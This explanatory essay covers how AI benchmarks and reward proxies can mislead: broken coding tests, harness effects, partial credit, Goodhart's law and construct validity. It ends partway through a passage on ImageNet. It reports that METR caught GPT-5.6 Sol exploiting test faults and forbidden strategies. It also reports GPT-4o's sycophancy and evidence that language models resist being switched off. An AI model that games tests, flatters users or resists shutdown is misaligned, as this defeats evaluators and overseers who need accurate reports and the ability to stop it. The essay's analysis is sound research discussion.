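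A penalty also helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. The paper reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which show that its confidence closely matched its accuracy after initial training but less closely after reinforcement learning. The proposed rule also gives every error the same penalty, so a wrong birthday loses as many points as a wrong dose of medicine, and a biography with one false detail loses as many as a biography with ten. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and think that penalties should ideally reflect the harm an error would do, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the application.

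Researchers are studying abstention. *I-CALM* (2026) examines incentives for models to abstain according to their confidence, and *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks inside models for the reason they answer instead. Developers' headline results have changed less. Three of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, yet a year later the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* still gave single percentages for GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of difficult questions. A separate row gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test.

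### When passing the tests counts as a fix

Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, so a coding benchmark can't compare a model's code with a recorded answer word for word. Builders instead use unit tests, short programs that run part of the software and check the result. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem starts with a bug report or feature request that the project's programmers have since resolved. The model gets this text and the code from before the change, but not the tests.

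The model's change has to pass two sets of tests. The first set failed on the old code and passes once somebody has fixed the problem. The second passed all along and checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. If $T_j(x)$ is 1 when change $x$ passes test $j$ and 0 when it fails, the score is

$$s(x) = T_1(x) \times T_2(x) \times \dots \times T_m(x)$$

One unsuitable test is therefore enough to fail a correct repair. If each of 20 tests had an independent 2% chance of rejecting a correct repair over an irrelevant detail, about a third of correct repairs would fail ($1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$). Looser tests would let more incomplete repairs through. Passing the tests also doesn't show that the project's maintainers would accept the code.

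OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of a test that is too strict. A user had asked for a diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the request, so a programmer who met the request with a function of another name would fail. In another problem, the original repair fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The tests check all three, but the model receives a description of only one.

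OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of these, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138: tests that were too strict in 35.5%, tests for features missing from the description in 18.8%, and other faults in 5.1%.

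These faults mostly push scores down. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If nobody could pass any of them by following the description, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The leading score had just risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. But OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so its audit was unlikely to find tests that let bad repairs pass. Contamination pushed scores up, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

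OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of all the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

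This time the faults pushed scores in both directions, so correcting the benchmark could raise or lower a model's score. Strict tests and missing requirements made good repairs fail, while tests with low coverage let incomplete ones pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with the higher score passed 587 tasks, and at least 56 of them must have been tasks that the agents judged broken, even if it passed every other task.

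OpenAI conducted both audits itself, and because it sells coding models, it benefits when people blame a benchmark for its models' failures. Its second audit also relied partly on its own AI agents. But that audit reported faults that inflate scores, and the engineers found more broken tasks than the agents did. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for other reasons.

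### One model, two harnesses

A score can also change when the questions and the model stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its metric compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. To play, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and controls what it keeps from earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for one model in two harnesses:

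| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

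OpenAI had argued for these settings before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI's customers use its models with both settings on. ARC Prize answers that a shared, minimal harness gives a fair comparison between companies, and it now publishes both results.

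Someone choosing a product has reason to prefer OpenAI's conditions, and someone comparing models from several companies has reason to prefer the shared ones, but mixing the two is a mistake. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures came from different harnesses, and that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

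### Credit for unfinished work

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. The binary score counts only tasks in which the agent earns full credit, while the partial score also gives credit when the agent passes only some of the checkpoints.

| Model, several actions per step | Binary score | Partial score |
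|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Opus 4.7 completes more tasks than GPT-5.5 but scores slightly lower on partial credit. The benchmark includes partial credit because a binary score can't distinguish an agent that achieves nothing from one that misses only the last check. Partial credit is therefore useful to researchers who want to see progress. But an employee whose expense claim is 90% complete may still not get her money, so the binary score matters more to her.

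The two scores can differ greatly even when an agent rarely fails a checkpoint. If it had an independent 97% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, its expected partial score would be 97%, but it would finish only about 44% of tasks ($0.97^{27} \approx 0.44$).

The builders treat the binary score as the main one. OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra, listed in the results table as a partial score on the offline version. That version has 82 of the 108 tasks, according to *RSIAgent* (2026), which used it to test another agent. The 72.6% and the 20.6% for Opus 4.8 are therefore different metrics on different sets of tasks. Neither percentage necessarily reflects harm done along the way. *OSWorld 2.0* checks some tasks separately for side effects, and describes how an agent could upload a project successfully while exposing a secret access key.

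### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

How a scoring rule treats cheating can matter even more than how it gives partial credit. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon isn't how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes.

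METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
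| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures is METR's usual practice, and it makes sense for someone who needs work done within the rules. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not cheated, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

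METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

### Averages and weights

Most benchmarks average the task scores to get a final score. Builders usually weight every task equally, as *RSIAgent* does, so each kind of work counts in proportion to its share of the collected tasks, whether or not that share reflects its importance.

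Two kinds of task from *OSWorld 2.0* show how this can decide a ranking. GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that need visual precision, but a lower one on tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user something. Some tasks may belong to both groups, but the example treats the groups as separate.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual precision (45 tasks) | 51.2 | 43.9 |
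| Asking the user (6 tasks) | 43.1 | 52.0 |
| Average with equal weight for each task | 50.2 | 44.9 |
| Average with equal weight for each kind | 47.2 | 48.0 |

GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.7 by more than five points if every task counts equally, but loses narrowly if the two kinds of task are weighted equally. Opus 4.7 leads whenever asking the user gets more than about 45% of the weight. A company whose agents handle customers' money might well give it that much weight, though it would want more than six tasks before relying on the result.

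Weights can change which of two models ranks higher only if neither is ahead on every kind of task, which is usually the case with leading models. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 (97.6% to 87.8%) and GPQA Diamond (96.0% to 93.7%) but loses on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% to 65.0%). Astra leads by 83.6 to 82.2 in a plain average of the three, but Fable 5.1 leads by 77.9 to 77.0 if Humanity's Last Exam counts twice.

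## What happens when the score is optimised

Once a ranking matters to customers or investors, developers work to raise the scores behind it. The usual warning is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote in 1975 about problems of monetary management in Britain.

The saying covers two situations. In one, a higher score still means a better result on average, but the improvement is smaller than the score suggests. In the other, raising the score beyond some point makes the result worse, which Neth calls proxy failure in *Against Proxy Optimization*. A proxy can also mislead before anyone tries to raise it, as health-care cost did when hospitals used it to measure need.

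### Picking the highest scorer

A score can become misleading through selection alone, without any training. Suppose that a company has many versions of a chatbot, and that each version's score $S$ is its true value $V$ plus random noise $Z$. Value and noise are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case becomes

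$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If value and noise have equal variance, a version that scores 4 points above average has an expected value only 2 points above average. Its high score probably reflects both value and noise, and because the two vary equally, each contributes half of the 4 points on average.

Searching through more versions still produces a better chatbot on average, although its value falls further short of its score. If both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 100 versions will have an average score of about 3.5 and an average value of about 1.8. For the highest-scoring of 10,000, those averages rise to about 5.4 and 2.7.

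Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, allowed this kind of selection. The votes feed into an Elo score, a rating also used in chess (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries during the period studied.

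In the paper's simulation, testing 10 variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. The researchers also entered several private variants on the real site and found that even a few could produce large gains. The Bradley–Terry model behind the rankings assumes that the published results are an unbiased sample, and selective publication breaks that assumption.

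The extra points are more misleading when the variants differ less. If the variants are identical, $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ is zero and the whole gain is luck. If some are better than others, part of the gain is real, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. The site could separate the real gain from luck by discarding the private votes and scoring the chosen model only on new ones.

### Errors with heavy tails

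If the noise in a score is normally distributed, a very high score is still a good sign, because large errors are extremely rare. But suppose value is normally distributed with variance 1 and the score is usually exact, except that a glitch adds 100 points for one candidate in 10,000. Most candidates that score above 3 have high values, and their average value is about 3.1. Only about one candidate in a billion has a value above 6, so nearly every score above 6 comes from a glitch. Raising the threshold from 3 to 6 therefore lowers the average value of the selected candidates to about 0, which removes almost all the benefit of selecting.

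Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of its exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ as $x$ grows, so there are glitches of every size. If the error is independent of value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of value, then under some further technical conditions

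$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + Z \geq t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

Candidates that pass an extremely high bar can be no better on average than candidates picked at random. But if the error is independent of value, its tail is light enough, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected candidates grows without limit as the bar rises.

Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in chatbot training. Developers often penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its starting version. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

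$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of response $y$ before and after training. Suppose that a faulty reward model gives some useless response a reward of a million. If training raises its probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, the average reward rises by about 99, yet the divergence is less than 0.001. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a chatbot can get an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence close to zero, while being no more useful than before.

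Kwa and colleagues then examined two public reward models to see whether this was likely in practice. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. This is somewhat reassuring, but the favourable theorem also requires the error to be independent of value, and they doubt that it is.

They give an example of what can happen without independence. Value is normal with variance 1. The score is exact for candidates whose value is more than 1 away from average, but for all the others it includes normal noise with variance 4. The noise has light tails and averages zero at every level of value. Yet very high scores come mostly from ordinary candidates with lucky errors, so the average value of those that pass the bar stops rising. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

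### When the target leaves something out

In the selection examples, the score included everything that mattered, plus an error. A score can also omit things people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this as a problem of limited resources.

The state of the world consists of $n$ features, $s_1$ to $s_n$, each with a lowest possible value $b_i$. True utility $U$ increases with every feature. A proxy $\tilde{U}$ includes only some of the features and increases with each of those. A constraint $C(s) \leq 0$ limits which states are possible, and raising any feature uses up resources. The system changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

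If this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is provably at its minimum there. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the system could not yet have reached the highest possible proxy value.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising income, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of these four features. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only income plus engagement. The table shows one possible route, with illustrative starting values and a minimum of 0 for each feature.

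| Income and engagement (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together, so a designer who checked the results then would be satisfied. Later, each small gain in income and engagement greatly reduces variety and well-being.

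The theorem doesn't show that the final state must be worse than the first. To prove that, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. It requires the set of states that satisfy $C(s) \leq 0$ and have at least a given level of utility to be bounded, so that moving far enough in any direction either violates the constraint or takes utility below that level. They prove that under this condition, maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility below any chosen level, provided some omitted feature can fall low enough.

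### Neth's two conditions

Neth objects that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. His example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can fall below 0. True utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, and the affordable states satisfy

$$2^x + 2^y \leq 20$$

Maximising the proxy drives $y$ to 0, which leaves $2^x = 19$ and $x \approx 4.25$. True utility therefore ends at about 4.25 wherever the process began, falling from 6 if it started at (3, 3) and rising from 4 if it started at (2, 2).

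Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to distinguish harmful optimisation from helpful optimisation. The theorem predicts a loss only if the lower limit on an omitted feature is low enough, and here beauty can't fall below 0.

It is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. If utility can never fall below some level, then every affordable state is at least that good. The constraint $C(s) \leq 0$ alone lets features fall forever, so the set is not compact. For instance, replacing $x + y$ with

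$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+y)}}$$

keeps utility between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order. Maximising $x$ from (3, 3) still makes things worse, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state that maximises true utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best possible outcome. In the example, the best state has $x$ and $y$ both at about 3.32, with a utility of about 6.64, so Minimal Balance holds wherever the process starts.

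*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. The condition holds at (3, 3), because the best state without beauty has a utility of only 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

Given the theorem about omitted features, Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain. But it gives designers a practical question to ask about a proposed target. The newspaper's editors could ask whether a page with no toxic comments but hardly any participants would be worse than today's. If so, the number of toxic comments is dangerous to minimise without limit.

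All these results describe where a process ends if it reaches the highest possible proxy value. They don't predict when the decline begins, so someone has to measure that in a real system. Actual Balance even allows true utility to fall from the first step. The model also leaves out uncertainty and assumes that the optimiser controls every feature, whereas other people and events may stop it from driving the features omitted from the proxy to their minimum.

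### The decline in learned reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the effects of optimising the scores given by reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. Asking people to judge enough responses would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then raise a proxy's score and check the gold score at every stage.

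They raised it in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a chatbot writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself so that the proxy rates its responses more highly. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting chatbot, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

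The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The $\alpha$ term produces the initial improvement, and the $\beta$ term eventually brings the score down. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score would peak when picking from about 1,400 responses, and at 200 billion it would be no higher than if the first response were always used.

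Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little. The chatbot's size mattered less. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

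Independent normal noise can't explain these curves, because with such noise the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think most of the decline comes from responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues also suspect the responses a proxy overrates tend to have features people dislike. That would explain why the gold score fell even though the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

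Later researchers found similar declines in direct alignment methods, which train a chatbot straight from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when the gold score is how often GPT-4 picks the chatbot's answers. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

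Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, it grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

When data is the limiting factor, further improvement therefore requires vastly more comparisons. Doubling the gain means quadrupling the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, the square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak gold score much better than $M$ or its square root did. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the comparisons were noisy.

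A gold model makes the decline measurable, but it is only a stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment can't capture the difference between what people choose and what they want. Aouad and colleagues have not tested their law on human preferences either. Real chatbots may therefore decline sooner than these curves suggest, because developers also face errors in the human judgements, including the hidden voting rule created by combining those judgements.

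Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily, may be a decline of this kind. Neth attributes it to training on human feedback, since users like being agreed with. Marks (2025) mentions in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 for being sycophantic. The withdrawal doesn't by itself show how much of the sycophancy came from optimising people's approval, because a company has no gold score to compare with its reward model's score.

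### Should alignment researchers share a score?

The same worry applies to scores that guide research. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, disagree about whether their field should have a common score to improve.

Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks part of alignment research should have a measurable target. Researchers who design model architectures can check whether a new design predicts text better with the same amount of computing, but alignment researchers often can't say what would count as progress. Marks argues that this makes it hard for newcomers to choose a project and for anyone to tell which approaches are working, so the field relies too much on the opinions of a few leading figures.

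He proposes a measure for alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden goals or bad behaviour. Researchers train a model with a known fault, then let an AI agent try to find it. A new tool counts as progress if it helps the agent succeed more often. In his team's first experiments, tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and for searching its training data seemed to help most.

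Richard Ngo, replying to the post, objects that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics". Great science, he says, develops new ways of understanding a subject, which nobody can score against the old ones. He argues that if physicists had adopted a metric after Galileo, they would have lost most of the later progress, because they couldn't have known which numbers mattered. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and expects any proxy designed for them to be bad.

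Marks agrees with that last statement but thinks his metric could be good. He replies that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. He also points out that architecture researchers could cheat on their metric, but that this hardly matters in practice. This is useful evidence that a field can work towards a shared score for years without ruining it. But their task, predicting text, is much easier to define and test than finding an unknown fault in a future AI system.

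Two other replies concern the tests themselves. Ryan Greenblatt finds the proposal reasonable, but his largest concern is that the planted faults will be too unlike the dangerous ones, so better scores won't mean better audits for dangerous faults. Fabien Roger thinks most of the value lies in building good faulty models. He expects a technique to succeed almost always or almost never on a given fault, so he would care little about raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%.

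Marks accepts that the tests are not ready. When he wrote, his team had only one high-quality model for open-ended audits, which had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build. The team had also used the same test to develop its agent and to evaluate it. Marks wants the tests to include faults that arose by accident, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, because tools that find planted faults may not find natural ones.

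For now, the proposal is more convincing as a way to compare tools than as a definition of an auditor's job. A repeatable test can reveal that a favourite method doesn't work, which is valuable even if the test covers few kinds of fault. If careers depended on the score, researchers would have good reason to neglect the faults it doesn't measure.

### Changing the proxy and stopping early

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the most direct remedy is to stop the system from changing any feature the proxy omits. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. But the designers would have to hold those features steady, and they may have omitted them because they couldn't measure them.

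Another remedy is to change the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

which is roughly the utility gained for each unit of resources spent on it. In Neth's example, this is $1/(2^x \ln 2)$ for happiness and $1/(2^y \ln 2)$ for beauty, so the scarcer feature always gives the better return. A designer who kept directing the system towards whichever was lower would end up near the best state, at (3.32, 3.32).

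A proxy made of the most sensitive features provably improves true utility for a while if the system does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to update the proxy in time. A system that wastes resources could do enormous damage for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately. If the designers can also hold the other features constant, they can reach the best possible state by repeatedly choosing the most and least sensitive features as the new proxy.

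Neth replies that anyone who could measure every feature and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies at once doesn't fully solve this problem, because they may all omit the same thing. He still thinks it is sensible to revise proxies, including benchmarks. When an AI system passes a test of intelligence and sceptics ask for a different test, people accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks asking for a new test is often a reasonable response to learning that a system can pass the old one without general intelligence. The request would be more convincing if the sceptics could explain what the old test left out.

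Chatbot developers can revise their proxy by collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model during the process. If they cover the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an additional gold score of

$$\beta d \log k$$

With four rounds, the gain is about $1.4\beta d$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula must fail once the rounds become too short. New reward models also don't reduce the loss from ordinary noise, which is part of $\alpha$.

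Neth suggests optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, and looking for a better one. This requires less information than choosing the ideal proxy, because people need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. They also need to be able to stop, but an institution may have legal reasons to continue, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth notes some evidence of such resistance in current language models, though it is unclear how much is role-play.

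Developers can also choose a stopping point in advance by limiting the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Aouad and colleagues' law suggests raising the limit in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the limit is too low, developers miss improvements their data could support, and if it is too high, they risk a decline. Neither rule protects against heavy-tailed errors, because a chatbot can exploit such errors while hardly diverging at all.

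Stopping when things get worse is difficult if the harm appears late or has several possible causes. The newspaper's filter might start blocking too many comments in March, while the readers it annoys gradually leave over the summer. If the newspaper also raised its subscription price in May, the editors may blame the price and leave the filter running.

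## How to test whether a score tracks the goal

To find out whether the filter or the higher price was driving readers away, the newspaper's editors could have shown unfiltered comments to a random half of their readers. Both halves would have faced the same price rise, so a difference in how many left would have pointed to the filter. Researchers rarely check benchmark scores this directly, because it takes months and needs a system that people already use. They usually have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

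### The evidence behind one claim

Salaudeen and colleagues sort this evidence into categories that psychologists developed for testing people. They apply the categories to the claim that a system can reason because it solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table lists the main questions, with examples of results that would weaken the claim.

| Evidence | Question | Result that would weaken the claim |
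|---|---|---|
| Content | Do Olympiad problems cover what reasoning includes? | None of the problems needs common sense |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with a standard people already trust, or predict later results? | High scorers do no better on an established test of common-sense reasoning |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other measures of reasoning? | Models rank quite differently on logic puzzles |
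| Discriminant | Do they agree less with measures of other things? | The scores follow a spelling test just as closely |
| External | Does the ability carry over to other settings? | The system fails when a textbook presents similar mathematics in another format |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Developers neglect other reasoning skills |

A correlation between two tests meant to measure the same ability (convergent evidence) means little unless those tests correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant evidence). If models that do well at the Olympiad also do well on logic puzzles, both tests may be measuring reasoning. But if the same models also spell better, the simplest explanation is that some models are better at everything, and the researcher has no reason yet to infer a separate reasoning ability.

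Many claims need only part of this evidence. A school that wants help with linear algebra can test the system on a few hundred linear algebra questions. If the school instead argues that Olympiad success shows mathematical reasoning, and that mathematical reasoning leads to success in linear algebra, it needs much more evidence because it has to defend both steps. Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against discarding a benchmark just because it fails to support the most ambitious claim someone has made for it.

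### What the builders of 445 benchmarks reported

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often the builders of language model benchmarks provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

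| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

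Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested. The figure for construct validity is based on a lenient standard, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. But a benchmark can be valid even if its builders never discussed validity, and the review could only record what they wrote. The experts' answers also involved some judgement. When two of them read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

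The lack of statistical tests matters most for small benchmarks. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular source of test questions, has two papers a year with 15 questions each. If a model answers 80% of the 30 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. A company could announce a five-point lead over a competitor and lose it on next year's questions.

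Bean and colleagues use the same exam to show how a benchmark can inherit a restriction that made sense for its original purpose. Candidates sit the AIME without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses the questions contains only those numbers, so its score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger ones, which are difficult for language models. The restriction does little harm when people take the exam, since a student who understands the method can use a calculator for larger numbers outside the exam, but a model without one may use the right method and still get the arithmetic wrong.

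To get a representative sample, benchmark builders could define the whole range of problems they care about and draw questions from it at random, or at random within each type. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used either method, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that happened to be available. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, models had to answer in a structured, machine-readable format such as JSON, so they may have lost points for a misplaced bracket, an error unrelated to the ability being tested. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and letting the model try again.

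### Why rankings survived when scores did not

The best case for benchmarks comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by following the original method as closely as they could. They collected photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. They then ran old and new classifiers on 10,000 of the new pictures.

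| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Every classifier scored much lower on the new test than on the original, and the drop for the best ones equalled about five years of progress. But the ranking hardly changed. The changes in order at the top mean little, because PNASNet and NASNet were within half a point of each other on both tests, and each new score has a margin of error of about one point.

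Recht and colleagues divided the increase in a classifier's error rate into three parts. Let $S$ be the old test set, drawn from a distribution $D$, and $S'$ the new one, drawn from $D'$. Writing $R$ for the error rate on each,

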